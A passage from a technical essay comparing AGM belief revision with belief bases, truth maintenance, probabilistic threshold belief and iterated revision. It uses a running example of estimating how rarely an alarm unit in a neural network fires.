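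So the agent's inference has to be limited as well. Suppose it believes only what it can derive from its base in, say, a thousand steps. Then W can be in the base without the agent believing S. An argument for S supplies intermediate results, and each one the agent stores brings the next within a thousand steps, until it reaches S. The base's logical consequences stay the same, but the agent believes more of them, as it should after an argument that adds no new fact. Almeida and Casals point to work of this kind by Wassermann (1999) on belief revision by agents with limited computing resources.

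Limited inference also allows for the presumption of independence. The base {W, ¬S} is inconsistent, but the agent has not yet noticed. This can't happen with belief sets, because the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence. There are many inconsistent bases, and they can be repaired in different ways. External revision, which is available only for bases, adds the new sentence first and then restores consistency. Here the agent adds S beside ¬S and then removes ¬S. If the agent believed R only because of ¬S, it also gives up R.

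Limiting the agent's inference is a good way to describe how a presumption fails, but most of the AGM theory is lost. Closure fails by design. Extensionality fails too, because the agent may not see that two sentences are equivalent and may react differently to them. The representation theorems no longer apply, because they assume full logical consequence. The result also depends on an arbitrary limit on inference steps, since an agent allowed a million steps might already have found S.

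Bernhard Nebel's theory of finite bases, which Doyle describes, removes the demand for omniscience from AGM's ranking of sentences. To respect dominance, an agent must know whether one sentence implies another before it can rank them, and in general no algorithm can decide this. Nebel ranks only the sentences in the base, and allows any order, whatever their logical relations. Choosing the best consistent part of the base by that ranking gives a contraction that satisfies all eight AGM postulates for contraction. The agent can therefore rank W above ¬S without checking whether they conflict. But Nebel's operations still use full logical consequence to find the consistent parts of the base, and an agent that could do that would discover at once that W rules out ¬S.

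### Recording the reasons

An older approach from artificial intelligence stores the reasoning itself. A truth maintenance system (also called a reason maintenance system) is part of a larger reasoning program and records what the program inferred from what. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, argued that this record lets a program update its beliefs step by step when it retracts a hypothesis, and find exactly which assumptions support a given belief.

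*Reason maintenance and belief revision* sets out a simplified version of the system Doyle built in 1979. Beliefs are nodes, and the system has no access to their meaning. A reason consists of an inlist of nodes, an outlist of nodes, and a consequent. The program must believe the consequent if it believes every node on the inlist and none on the outlist. It may believe a node only if a non-circular chain of valid reasons leads to it. The outlist allows the program to presume something until it learns otherwise.

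The alarm example fits this format well. Let P stand for "nothing known connects A and B".

| Reason | Inlist | Outlist | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are known | none | none | W |
| Presumption of independence | W | S | P |
| Without a connection the alarm is rare | P | none | R |
| If A and B coincide it is not rare, unless X | S | X | ¬R |
| If B and C are never active together it never fires | X | none | R |

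At first the program believes W, P and R. An argument for S adds a new reason with W on its inlist and S as its consequent. The program now believes S, so P loses its reason, and the program drops P and R and believes ¬R. An argument for X adds a reason for X in the same way, and the program drops ¬R and believes R again on different grounds. Its belief changes from R to ¬R and back, as in the first table of the alarm example, though it believes W throughout.

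The program avoids omniscience because it applies no logic beyond the reasons it holds. In Doyle's comparison with AGM, adding a premise corresponds to expansion, and removing every reason for a node corresponds to contraction. But adding a reason with something on its inlist, which is an ordinary step of argument, doesn't correspond directly to any AGM operation.

Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of reasons takes a lot of computation, that people rarely remember why they believe things, and that an entrenchment ordering can sometimes supply the information that the reasons contain. The point about human memory doesn't apply to algorithms. Doyle answered the other two by arguing that any entrenchment ordering rich enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much computation to update as the reasons themselves.

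For estimation, the approach has a different weakness, because somebody has to write each reason, including the one that tells the program that S makes the alarm common unless X holds. That reason summarises a calculation, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which the program does not perform. A person can work out every combination of a handful of arguments in advance, but thirty arguments have about a billion combinations. A program that works from recorded reasons can show which arguments an estimate rests on, but the rule for turning those arguments into a number has to come from elsewhere. The same reasons can also support more than one set of beliefs. If the program is to believe α unless it believes β, and β unless it believes α, it can accept either one alone. Doyle's system chooses by trying to stay close to its previous beliefs, so the same reasons can lead it to different beliefs, whereas an estimator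 must return one number for each set of arguments.

### Probabilities for logical sentences

Using probabilities does not by itself solve the problem, because ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, as AGM does. If an agent gives W probability 1, and W implies S, it must also give S probability 1. Conditioning on S, the standard way to learn it, then changes nothing, because the probability of R given S is the probability of R and S divided by 1, which equals the probability of R. Conditioning also cannot lower a probability of 1, but the heuristic probability that a sum of two cubes can be a cube fell from 1 to 0.

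Several authors have proposed ways to be uncertain about logical sentences, so that an agent could be sure of W and still give S a low probability. The best-known is *Logical Induction* by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016). Their reasoner revises its probabilities as it computes for longer. They treat these probabilities as prices for bets, and count a reasoner as good if no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit its prices for unlimited gains at limited risk. Such an agent can change its mind after learning the result of a calculation, which neither an AGM agent nor an ordinary Bayesian can do.

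Christiano and colleagues object that the proposals in this field mainly set coherence conditions and capture inductive reasoning. For example, a reasoner that sees whether a property holds for 1, 2 and so on should eventually predict well whether it holds for later numbers. Such a reasoner would not at first raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when shown the heuristic argument from the density of primes. It would learn to trust arguments of that kind after seeing many of them make good predictions. They think people may also have noticed that such arguments work without being able to say what makes one valid.

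Learning from a track record may be good enough for mathematicians, who can check thousands of conjectures against data, but it is less satisfactory for a rare failure of one network. The reasoner would have to use networks whose true alarm rates can be measured to learn how far to trust the step from S to 1%, and then hope that the lesson carries over to a network whose rate can't be measured. The estimator, by contrast, is supposed to accept the step because of what the argument contains. Still, as Christiano and colleagues allow, a theory of logical probability might help to judge a proposed estimator, even though it does not provide one.

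### Withdrawing a faulty argument

In the alarm example, the argument for S is sound, and X later overrides it. Suppose instead that the analyst misread the sign of a weight, so the argument for S is wrong. A perfect estimator would have rejected it, but analysts make mistakes and will have to retract some arguments they accepted.

In AGM this calls for a contraction, which has to satisfy the disputed recovery postulate:

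K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Adding p back restores every old belief because contraction by p only adds worlds in which p is false to those the agent considers possible, and adding p again removes exactly those worlds. This is often the right result. *Revising the AGM Postulates* (Fermé 1999) repeats an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who feels in his pocket for his key, doesn't find it, stops believing that he has it, and then finds it half a second later. His other beliefs should be the same as before.

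Hansson also produced the best-known counterexample to recovery. He has read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, so he believes that she had a child. When a knowledgeable friend tells him that the book is a novel, he gives up the belief that she had a child, and with it the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter. Then a reliable source tells him that Cleopatra did have a child. He should believe this without returning to the belief that she had a son and a daughter. But recovery requires him to keep the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter" during the contraction, so he believes in both again, even though his only source for them is a novel.

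A version with numbers shows how specific the unwanted conclusions can be. An agent believes that x is divisible by 2 and by 6. It gives up divisibility by 2, so it must also give up divisibility by 6. Then it learns that x is divisible by 8. This implies divisibility by 2, so recovery restores the belief that x is divisible by 6, and the agent concludes that x is divisible by 24.

Makinson defended the recovery postulate. He argued that counterexamples appear only when we use the idea that the agent believes one thing *only because* of another. A belief set contains no such information, and in a "naked" theory, with no record of what supports what, recovery is acceptable. Hansson replied that actual human beliefs always have this structure of support. Nobody has clear intuitions about naked theories, so they supply neither counterexamples nor confirming examples.

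Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, defend the postulate differently. They hold that it should apply when the same source removes a belief and then restores it, because the source has withdrawn its own objection. When the sources differ, as they do with the friend and the reliable source, the objection still stands and recovery need not apply. This seems a fair account of the examples, but it too relies on information that a belief set does not contain.

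Dropping recovery while keeping belief sets has proved difficult. Hansson proposed core-retainment, a condition that looks weaker than recovery. It says that an agent may drop q when giving up p only if q contributes in some way to its beliefs implying p. For belief sets, however, core-retainment implies recovery. Fermé's solution adds a selection mechanism that picks which conditionals of the form "if p, then q" to discard along with p. He describes it as a stand-in for the structure of reasons that Makinson left out.

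Belief bases handle the case directly. Suppose an agent's only basic beliefs about the alarm network are S and X, both taken from a report. The report turns out to describe another network, so the agent gives up "S or X", and with it both S and X. A reliable analysis then shows that at least one of the two connections exists, but not which. The base now contains only "S or X", and the agent draws no further conclusion. An AGM agent would recover both S and X and again be certain that the alarm never fires.

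### Storing conclusions or storing arguments

Makinson's point about naked theories applies to any agent that stores only its conclusions. A heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments, so withdrawing a faulty one only requires deleting it and rerunning the estimator on the rest. A kind of recovery then holds for arguments, because deleting one and putting it back gives the same set and so the same estimate. Recovery does not hold for conclusions, and the Cleopatra example shows why it shouldn't, since a conclusion can come back with a different argument behind it.

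In the following sequence, two separate analyses support S and both turn out to be wrong. The agent in the last column follows AGM and keeps no record of arguments. It starts without the weights, because otherwise no argument would change its beliefs.

| Event | Estimate from the arguments that remain | Estimate supports R? | Agent that stores only conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 0.1% | Yes | Believes ¬S, ¬X, R |
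| First analysis supports S | 1% | No | Believes S, ¬X, ¬R |
| Second analysis supports S | 1% | No | No change |
| First analysis fails | 1% | No | Cannot tell whether S still has support |
| Second analysis fails | 0.1% | Yes | Gives up S, does not regain R |

When the first analysis fails, the agent should not contract by S, because the second analysis still supports S. But accepting the second analysis did not change the agent's beliefs, so the agent has no record of it. A truth maintenance system handles this case correctly because it keeps a belief as long as one valid reason for it remains.

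When the second analysis fails as well, the agent should give up S, and contraction is the only AGM operation that removes a belief without adding one. But the result of a contraction is always a subset of the old beliefs. Those beliefs contained ¬R and were consistent, so R was not among them and cannot be in the result. At best the agent suspends judgement on R, although the estimate has returned to 0.1%. Revising by ¬S could bring R back, but nobody has shown that S is false. Some critics object to the subset requirement for a related reason. They argue that an agent usually gives up a belief because it has learned something, and that the result should include the new information. Here the agent has learned that an argument failed, and AGM would need sentences about arguments in its language to express that.

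A belief base does no better unless it stores the presumption as a default. External revision removed ¬S from the base when S arrived, and removing S does not put ¬S back. In Doyle's format, the presumption survives because it is a standing reason with S on its outlist. It stops applying when S is among the program's current beliefs and applies again when S is not.

To recompute from the remaining arguments, the estimator has to keep every argument it has accepted, and it may have to repeat much of its work after each withdrawal. Truth maintenance reduces the work by tracing which beliefs depended on the withdrawn reason and leaving the rest unchanged. This may be harder for an estimator, because the effect of one argument depends on which others are present. For example, withdrawing S leaves the estimate at 0 if the argument for X is also in the set, but lowers it from 1% to 0.1% otherwise.

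## Should a conclusion survive an argument that does not contradict it?

In the alarm example, Vacuity conflicts with the estimate when the agent does not know the weights, accepts R (the alarm is rare) and has no view on S (units A and B coincide) or X. If the agent then learns S, Vacuity requires it to keep R, although the estimate rises from 0.1% to 1% and an agent that follows the estimate would give up R.

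The agent initially considers four worlds possible, and R is true in all of them. Learning S removes the two in which S is false, and Vacuity allows no other change. Removing worlds cannot add one where R is false, so the agent still believes R. The problem arises earlier, when the agent accepts R without a view on S. "If S, then R" follows from R, so the agent already believes that the alarm would be rare even if A and B coincided. The analysis does not support that belief, because the 0.1% came from treating A and B as unrelated. Given S, the best guess is that the alarm is not rare.

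### Inconclusive evidence

S counts against R without refuting it, since the alarm might still be rare for some other reason. We can use probabilities to see how often this can happen. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.85, a kind of rule philosophers call the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Suppose also that the agent learns by conditioning, which sets the probability of every excluded possibility to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Here E is a new piece of information, and R can now be any conclusion.

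| Possibility | Probability at first | Probability after learning E |
|---|---|---|
| R and not-E | 0.70 | 0 |
| R and E | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| not-R and E | 0.14 | 0.47 |

At first R has a probability of 0.86, so the agent believes it. Then the agent learns E, and the probability of R falls to 0.53. Vacuity still requires the agent to believe R, because E is consistent with what it believed before.

The example depends on the exact probabilities. If the threshold is 0.8 and the three initial probabilities are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, in the order of the table, then R and "not both R and E" each have a probability of 0.85, so the agent believes both. Together they imply not-E, which has a probability of only 0.70. E would then contradict the agent's beliefs taken together, and Vacuity would not apply.

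Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, tell a story with the same structure. An agent knows that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows the agent car keys and a driver's licence, and Havit does nothing. The agent thinks Nogot probably owns a Ford, and that Havit owning one is slightly more probable than neither owning one, so it believes one of them does. Then it learns that Nogot was pretending. This is compatible with its belief, because Havit might own a Ford, but the belief rested almost entirely on Nogot. The table fits the story if the probability is 0.70 that Nogot owns a Ford, 0.16 that Havit does and 0.14 that neither does. R in the alarm example likewise rests on the single presumption that A and B are unrelated.

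*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) defends the postulates as a description of rational revision, so that counterexamples from real life show only that people revise irrationally. This is a fair answer to cases where people drop beliefs carelessly, but not to cases where the agent calculates from exact frequencies. In an example from *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018), an urn holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square, and someone draws one object at random. At a threshold of 0.85, the agent's only substantial belief is that the object is either not red or a circle, which is true of nine of the ten objects. The agent then learns that the object is red. An AGM agent keeps the old belief and concludes that the object is a circle, although one red object in three is a square. The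 threshold agent believes only that the object is red.

Shear and Fitelson prove that whenever the threshold rule breaks Vacuity and the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence, the AGM agent ends up with every belief the threshold agent has and some more. Vacuity makes the agent bolder in these cases because the agent keeps its earlier beliefs and combines them with the new information to draw further conclusions.

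Evidence can reverse a belief without contradicting it. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, describe a deck of cards that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to be a trick deck of 52 Aces of Spades. With a belief threshold of 0.85, the agent believes that the deck is ordinary. It then draws an Ace of Spades, which is consistent with an ordinary deck. But an ordinary deck has only a 1 in 52 chance of producing that card, so the probability of a trick deck rises to just over 85%, and the agent now believes that the deck is a trick deck.

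### A thousand safe classes

Threshold belief has its own problem, which arises before the agent learns anything. If a network's inputs fall into 1,000 classes, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing a failure, an agent with a threshold of 0.99 believes of each class that it contains no failure. But the probability that no class contains a failure is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, so the agent cannot accept the conjunction of these beliefs, and its beliefs are not closed under consequence. With 5,000 such classes, the chance of at least one failure is above 99%, so the agent believes that some class contains a failure and also believes of each class that it contains none.

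This is a version of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with one winning ticket, each ticket will probably lose, yet some ticket will win. As Lin and Kelly note, for any threshold t below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets makes the threshold agent's beliefs inconsistent, so seven tickets are enough at a threshold of 0.85.

An AGM agent that holds all thousand beliefs must also believe their conjunction, that the whole network is free of failures, which has a probability of 37%. To avoid this, it must give up its belief about some of the classes, although the evidence is the same for all of them. An estimator that uses probabilities doesn't face this choice, because it can report a 0.1% chance of failure for each class and 63% for the network, and neither figure implies that the other is zero.

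### The golden threshold

Shear and Fitelson show that the AGM postulates Success, Inclusion and Extensionality always hold for an agent that updates by conditioning and believes every proposition whose probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the agent believes only what it is certain of, and all six basic postulates hold. All six also hold for thresholds above one half, up to a limit of about 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio), provided the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after it learns something.

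For the proof, suppose the agent believes R, then learns E, which does not contradict its beliefs, and no longer believes R. Let t be the threshold and x the probability that R and E are both true.

- The agent did not believe "not both R and E", because together with R that would have ruled out E. So 1 − x < t.
- The agent did not already believe E, because an agent with closed beliefs loses none of them by learning something it believes. So the probability of E was below t.
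- After learning E, the probability of R is x divided by the probability of E. This is below t, so x < t<sup>2</sup>.

Together these give 1 − t < t<sup>2</sup>, which is true only if t is above 0.618. In the table, 1 − t is 0.15, x is 0.16 and t<sup>2</sup> is 0.72, so a failure is possible.

The condition on the agent's later beliefs matters because consistent beliefs can become inconsistent when the agent learns something. An agent that is 90% sure of not-E, and divides the other 10% equally among three ways E could be true, has consistent and closed beliefs at a threshold of 0.6. If it learns E, each of the three has a probability of one third, so each is two-thirds likely to be false, which is above the threshold. The agent then believes that each is false, although one of them must be true.

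A threshold of 0.618 is low. Shear and Fitelson use a theorem of Kevin Dorst's to connect thresholds to stakes. If a true belief has value r and a false one has value −w, the agent does best on average by believing whatever has a probability above w/(r + w). A threshold of at most 0.618 therefore means that a false belief is at most 1.618 times as bad as a true one is good. Anyone who has to decide whether a catastrophic failure is rare will probably think a mistaken "yes" is much worse than that. If a mistaken "yes" is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 0.99, far outside the range where agreement with Vacuity is guaranteed.

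### Believing only what will last

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory reconciles probability with AGM by requiring the strongest proposition an agent believes to be stable. A proposition is stable if its probability would stay above some level, such as one half, whatever the agent learned that was compatible with it. In *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026) restate this test for the level of one half. Each world in which the proposition is true must be more probable than all the worlds in which it is false put together. They relate the test to the lottery problem by showing that beliefs defined by a probability threshold are closed under consequence only if the strongest of them passes, and that any proposition that passes is the strongest belief of an agent whose threshold equals its probability.

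R passes in the table above because the less probable of its two worlds has a probability of 0.16, and not-R has only 0.14. R therefore survives E under Leitgeb's revision, with a probability of 0.53. His agent can satisfy Vacuity because a belief that initially needed a probability of 0.85 may afterwards need only a probability above one half.

The alarm example has a different result. Given S, the alarm is probably not rare, so the world with S and ¬R is more probable than any world with S and R. A stable belief therefore cannot include R and leave S open. On Leitgeb's theory, an agent without a view on S should not have believed R. This removes the conflict with Vacuity, but the agent loses a conclusion that the estimate supported.

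An agent can lose surprisingly many beliefs this way. Goodman and Salow consider a fair coin that someone flips until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, they think the agent should believe that heads will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, the agent should give up that belief and believe only that heads will come within eight, which breaks Vacuity. Stability rules out even the original belief, because heads is as likely to come first on the seventh flip as to come later, with a probability of 1/128 each. The same happens with any other number of flips. For the thousand classes of inputs, if the agent distinguishes every combination of failing and safe classes, the only informative belief that passes is that at least one class is safe.

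### An impossibility theorem

Lin and Kelly ask whether any rule for turning probabilities into beliefs could work with AGM revision. An agent that learns E can condition its probabilities on E and then apply the rule, or apply the rule first and then revise the resulting beliefs by E. The rule tracks conditioning if both orders always give the same beliefs. An agent with such a rule could set its probabilities aside and reason with sentences alone.

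They prove that if a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible rule can track conditioning and satisfy both Inclusion and Vacuity. A sensible rule meets four conditions:

- It never produces inconsistent beliefs.
- For each answer, there is a whole region of probabilities, and not just isolated points, in which the agent believes it.
- There is also a region in which the agent's strongest belief leaves two or more answers open.
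- If the agent believes an answer, it still believes it when that answer's probability rises and the others shrink in proportion.

These conditions are hard to reject, and the theorem doesn't depend on thresholds, so adjusting a threshold doesn't avoid it. Shear and Fitelson's result is compatible with the theorem because it covers only probabilities whose threshold beliefs are consistent and closed. It doesn't cover even a case with three equally likely answers. Leitgeb's agent gives up exact tracking. Conditioning would support everything the agent believes after an AGM revision, but it might support further beliefs too.

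Lin and Kelly give up Vacuity. Under their rule, the agent rejects an answer if some other answer is more than a fixed number of times as probable. If that number is 4.5 in the Ford story, the agent rejects "nobody", because Nogot is five times as probable. Nogot is only about 4.4 times as probable as Havit, so Havit remains possible, and the agent believes that one of the two owns a Ford. After it learns that Nogot does not, the odds between Havit and nobody are 16 to 14. Neither is 4.5 times as probable as the other, so the agent suspends judgement. Conditioning never changes the odds between answers that remain possible, so the agent can work this out from its earlier comparisons alone.

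An AGM plausibility ordering can't reproduce this. The world where nobody owns a Ford ranks below the world where Nogot does, but the world where Havit does ranks neither above nor below either of them. In an AGM ordering, any two worlds are comparable, so if the Nogot and Havit worlds are equally plausible and the nobody world is less plausible than the Nogot world, the nobody world is also less plausible than the Havit world. Once Nogot is ruled out, the agent must then conclude that Havit owns a Ford.

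Goodman and Salow object that the odds rule can lead an agent to believe something improbable. In the card example, if each card of the ordinary deck counts as a separate answer, the trick deck has a probability of 10% and each of the 52 other answers has about 1.7%. The trick deck is then nearly six times as probable as any other answer, so with the same limit of 4.5 the agent believes, before drawing a card, that the deck is the trick deck, although this belief has a 90% chance of being wrong.

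### Presumed independence as a belief

AGM can avoid the clash in the alarm example if the agent initially believes ¬S, as in the ranked table of worlds, because S then contradicts its beliefs.

The card example allows the same reply. Goodman and Salow hold that what an agent believes depends on the question it is considering. If it asks only whether the deck is ordinary, drawing the Ace of Spades reverses its belief without contradicting it. If it also asks whether it will draw the Ace of Spades, it starts out believing that it won't, and the draw contradicts that. They prove that such reversals never happen when new evidence changes the odds between answers only by ruling some out. In some cases, though, only a very fine-grained question meets this condition. Before a hundred flips of a fair coin, an agent can reasonably believe that at most 90 will land heads. The first flip changes the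 odds between totals, so the agent would have to ask for the exact sequence. All 2<sup>100</sup> sequences are equally likely, so it could then have no belief about the number of heads.

For a network, this approach requires too many beliefs. ¬S means only that A and B do not coincide exactly. Suppose the agent learns from an argument that they are active together on 6% of inputs. This is compatible with ¬S, but the estimated alarm rate becomes 6% × 10%, or 0.6%, and the agent should give up R. The argument would contradict the agent's beliefs only if the agent had already believed something stronger, for instance that A and B are active together on fewer than 5% of inputs.

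Beliefs about pairs aren't enough either. A, B and C could be pairwise independent, with each pair active together on exactly 1% of inputs, and those inputs could be the same for every pair. The alarm would then fire on 1% of inputs, ten times the original estimate. The agent therefore needs a belief about the three units jointly. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and an agent with no information about them would have to presume that all the units are independent.

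Each of these beliefs may be reasonable on its own, but closure makes the agent believe their conjunction. If each pair had just a 0.1% chance of being related, independently of the others, there would be about 500 related pairs on average. The agent would believe that there were none, although the probability of that would be about 10<sup>−217</sup>. This is the lottery problem again, in a worse form than with the thousand classes. Since training adjusts all the weights together, related pairs are likely to be far more common than 0.1%.

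A defender could read these as working assumptions, which the agent drops as soon as something contradicts them. That seems the best reading, and it gives the right result for S. But R follows from the same assumptions, so accepting R would no longer mean that R is probable. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network would also have to know whether the agent accepts R because of an analysis or because nobody has checked.

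The presumption of independence, as Christiano and colleagues use it, requires less. They multiply the two probabilities because they have no reason to guess that the correlation is either positive or negative. The product is a best guess, which people can use without believing it is exactly right. The average roll of a die is 3.5, but no die lands on 3.5. Similarly, one can use 1% as the estimate for A and B together while being almost certain that the true figure is different.

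A best guess can also change in response to an argument that makes S more likely without establishing it. Suppose an analysis shows that A and B read many of the same earlier units, and someone estimates a 20% chance that they coincide, treating them as independent otherwise. The estimated alarm rate is then 0.28%, and R should be kept. At a 50% chance, the rate is 0.55%, and R should be given up. The switch comes at 4/9, or about 44%. An AGM agent can keep ¬S or give it up, but nothing in its entrenchment ordering determines that it should switch at 44%.

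## What happens when one revision follows another?

In the alarm example, the agent learns X after revising its beliefs by S, so the outcome depends on the state in which the earlier revision left it. AGM theory describes only part of that state. Given the ranked table of worlds, an agent that learns S must come to believe S, ¬X and ¬R, because these hold in the most plausible S-world. That world therefore comes first in the agent's new ordering, but the postulates do not restrict the rest of the ordering, as Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*.

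The other five worlds can be in any of 541 orders. When the agent learns X, only the order of two of them matters: the world with ¬S, X and R, and the world with S, X and R. If the world with ¬S is ahead, the agent gives up S. If the world with S is ahead, it keeps S, and if the two are level, it suspends judgement on S. All three responses satisfy the eight postulates.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, concluded that AGM is too weak to protect an agent's conditional beliefs during revision. A conditional belief is a readiness to believe one thing on learning another. In one of their examples, an agent sees a distant animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer, the agent sees clearly that it is red, and so believes that it is a red bird. An expert then finds that the animal is not a bird. The agent should still believe that it is red, because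 colour has nothing to do with being a bird.

AGM doesn't guarantee that the agent will still believe the animal is red after the expert says it isn't a bird. Once the agent has seen the colour, it ranks "red bird" as most plausible, but AGM allows any ordering of the other three combinations. If "non-bird that is not red" ranks above "red non-bird", the agent responds to the expert by concluding that the animal is not red, although it saw the colour and nobody has disputed it.

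### From belief sets to epistemic states

Darwiche and Pearl's remedy was to add four postulates, C1 to C4. In their first version, from 1994, revision still took a belief set and a sentence and returned a new belief set. C2 requires that an agent who learns a sentence and then learns something that contradicts it end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had learned only the later sentence. According to Jin and Thielscher's *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (2006), Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann were the first to notice that C2 is inconsistent with AGM revision of belief sets.

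An example with two agents shows the conflict. Ann believes only that at least one of S and X is true. Ben believes only that if X is true, S is too. Both then learn S, which contradicts neither agent's beliefs, so each adds it. Since S implies both "S or X" and "if X, then S", Ann and Ben now have identical belief sets, containing only S and its consequences.

Then both learn that S is false. By C2, Ann should believe what she would have believed if she had learned ¬S at the start, which is that X holds and the alarm never fires. By the same reasoning, Ben should believe ¬X. But if the result of a revision depends only on the belief set and the new sentence, Ann and Ben must end up with the same beliefs, so at least one of them breaks C2.

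In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl removed the conflict by making revision act on epistemic states, which contain an agent's beliefs and the plausibility ordering that governs its later revisions. After learning S, Ann and Ben have the same beliefs but different orderings. Among the worlds where S is false, Ann ranks those with X as more plausible and Ben ranks those without X as more plausible, so they can respond differently if they then learn ¬S.

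The AGM postulates carry over almost unchanged, except that two agents now have to respond alike only if they share an epistemic state, not just a belief set. Jin and Thielscher argue that AGM meant this all along. On their reading, the 1985 theory took one belief set as fixed background, and Katsuno and Mendelzon's restatement added the condition on agents with equal belief sets. Booth and Meyer think the new version is slightly too weak because it allows an agent to form one ordering on learning p and another on learning ¬¬p, and so to react differently to later information. They require logically equivalent sentences to produce the same ordering as well as the same beliefs.

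### The four postulates

Ψ is an epistemic state, Ψ ∗ p is the state after the agent learns p, and Bel(Ψ) is the belief set of Ψ. In each postulate, the agent learns p and then q.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Condition on the ordering when the agent learns p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then Bel((Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q) = Bel(Ψ ∗ q) | A more specific sentence makes the earlier, more general one redundant. | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves. |
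| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then Bel((Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q) = Bel(Ψ ∗ q) | A later sentence that contradicts the earlier one cancels its effect on belief. | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If p ∈ Bel(Ψ ∗ q), then p ∈ Bel((Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q) | If the agent would believe p on learning q, it still would after learning p. | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world remains so. |
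| C4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(Ψ ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q) | Learning p cannot be what leads the agent to reject p on learning q. | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world remains so. |

Darwiche and Pearl proved that, given the AGM postulates for epistemic states, each of the four is equivalent to the condition beside it. To see why for C2, take any two worlds where p is false, and let q be the sentence true only in those two. An agent that learns q believes whatever holds in the more plausible of the two, so its beliefs show which one it ranks higher. Under C2, those beliefs are the same whether or not the agent learned p first, so learning p doesn't change the order. Conversely, if all the ¬p-worlds keep their order, then for any q that implies ¬p, the most plausible q-worlds stay the same, and so do the agent's beliefs after learning q.

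Together, the conditions allow the p-worlds to move forward as a group relative to the ¬p-worlds, but never back. They do not specify how far the group moves.

In the bird example, C4 prevents the worst outcome, in which the agent concludes that the animal is not red. Before seeing the colour, the agent would not have concluded this on hearing that the animal was not a bird, so it must not do so after seeing the colour. C4 does not require the agent to keep believing that the animal is red.

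C2 is the only one of the four that forces an agent to retain old beliefs. Jin and Thielscher show this with an operator called amnesic revision, under which an agent keeps all its beliefs if the new sentence is consistent with them and otherwise keeps only the new sentence. The operator satisfies all eight AGM postulates and also C1, C3 and C4. If Ann starts with "S or X", learns S and then learns ¬S, amnesic revision leaves her with no view on X. C2 requires her to return to "S or X" and conclude X.

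When an agent with the ranked table learns S, the four postulates allow 16 of the 541 possible orders of the remaining worlds. If the agent then learns X, it keeps S under five of these orders, suspends judgement on S under three, and gives up S under eight.

### Three ways to reorder the worlds

Several people have proposed rules that determine the whole new ordering. Three of these rules are standard points of reference, and all three satisfy C1 to C4.

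- **Natural revision**, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible p-worlds to the front and leaves everything else as it was.
- **Lexicographic revision**, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, puts every p-world ahead of every ¬p-world and keeps the old order within each group.
- **Restrained revision**, Booth and Meyer's own proposal, moves the most plausible p-worlds to the front and otherwise keeps the old order, except that where a p-world and a ¬p-world were level, the p-world now comes first.

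Natural revision changes the ordering as little as AGM allows, and lexicographic revision changes it as much as C1 to C4 allow. The table applies all three to the ranked alarm example.

| Place after learning S | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, ¬X, ¬R | S, ¬X, ¬R | S, ¬X, ¬R |
| 2 | ¬S, ¬X, R | ¬S, ¬X, R | S, ¬X, R |
| 3 | S, ¬X, R, level with ¬S, X, R | S, ¬X, R | S, X, R |
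| 4 | S, X, R, level with ¬S, ¬X, ¬R | ¬S, X, R | ¬S, ¬X, R |
| 5 | | S, X, R | ¬S, X, R |
| 6 | | ¬S, ¬X, ¬R | ¬S, ¬X, ¬R |
| **Beliefs after then learning X** | **¬S, X, R** | **¬S, X, R** | **S, X, R** |

Under lexicographic revision, the agent ends up believing both things it has learned. Under the other two, it goes back to believing that A and B do not coincide, although an analysis has shown that they do and X is perfectly compatible with that. (In the reverse order, natural and restrained revision would lose X instead.)

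Booth and Chandler's *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision* gives formulas that confirm these results. Under each rule, an agent that learns p and then q ends up with the beliefs it would have had on learning either "p and q" at once or q alone. Lexicographic revision gives the joint result whenever p and q can both be true. Natural revision gives it only if q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p. Restrained revision gives it in that case and also if p is compatible with what the agent would believe after learning q alone. Here the agent believes ¬X after learning S and would believe ¬S after learning X alone, so under both natural and restrained revision it ends up with the beliefs it would have had without learning S.

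All three agents get R right. They believe that the alarm is rare, and the estimate from S and X together is 0. Suppose the network has a second alarm that fires whenever A and B are both active. An estimator that takes S as an argument puts the second alarm's rate at 10%, while an agent that has gone back to ¬S and treats the units as unrelated would put it at 1%.

The loss is also only partial, because the epistemic state contains more than the beliefs. If a further analysis shows X to be false, C2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed without X, namely S, ¬X and ¬R. So under all three rules the agent regains S and gives up R, which agrees with the estimate of 1%. An agent that stored only a belief set could not do this.

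### Why a presumption makes agents forget

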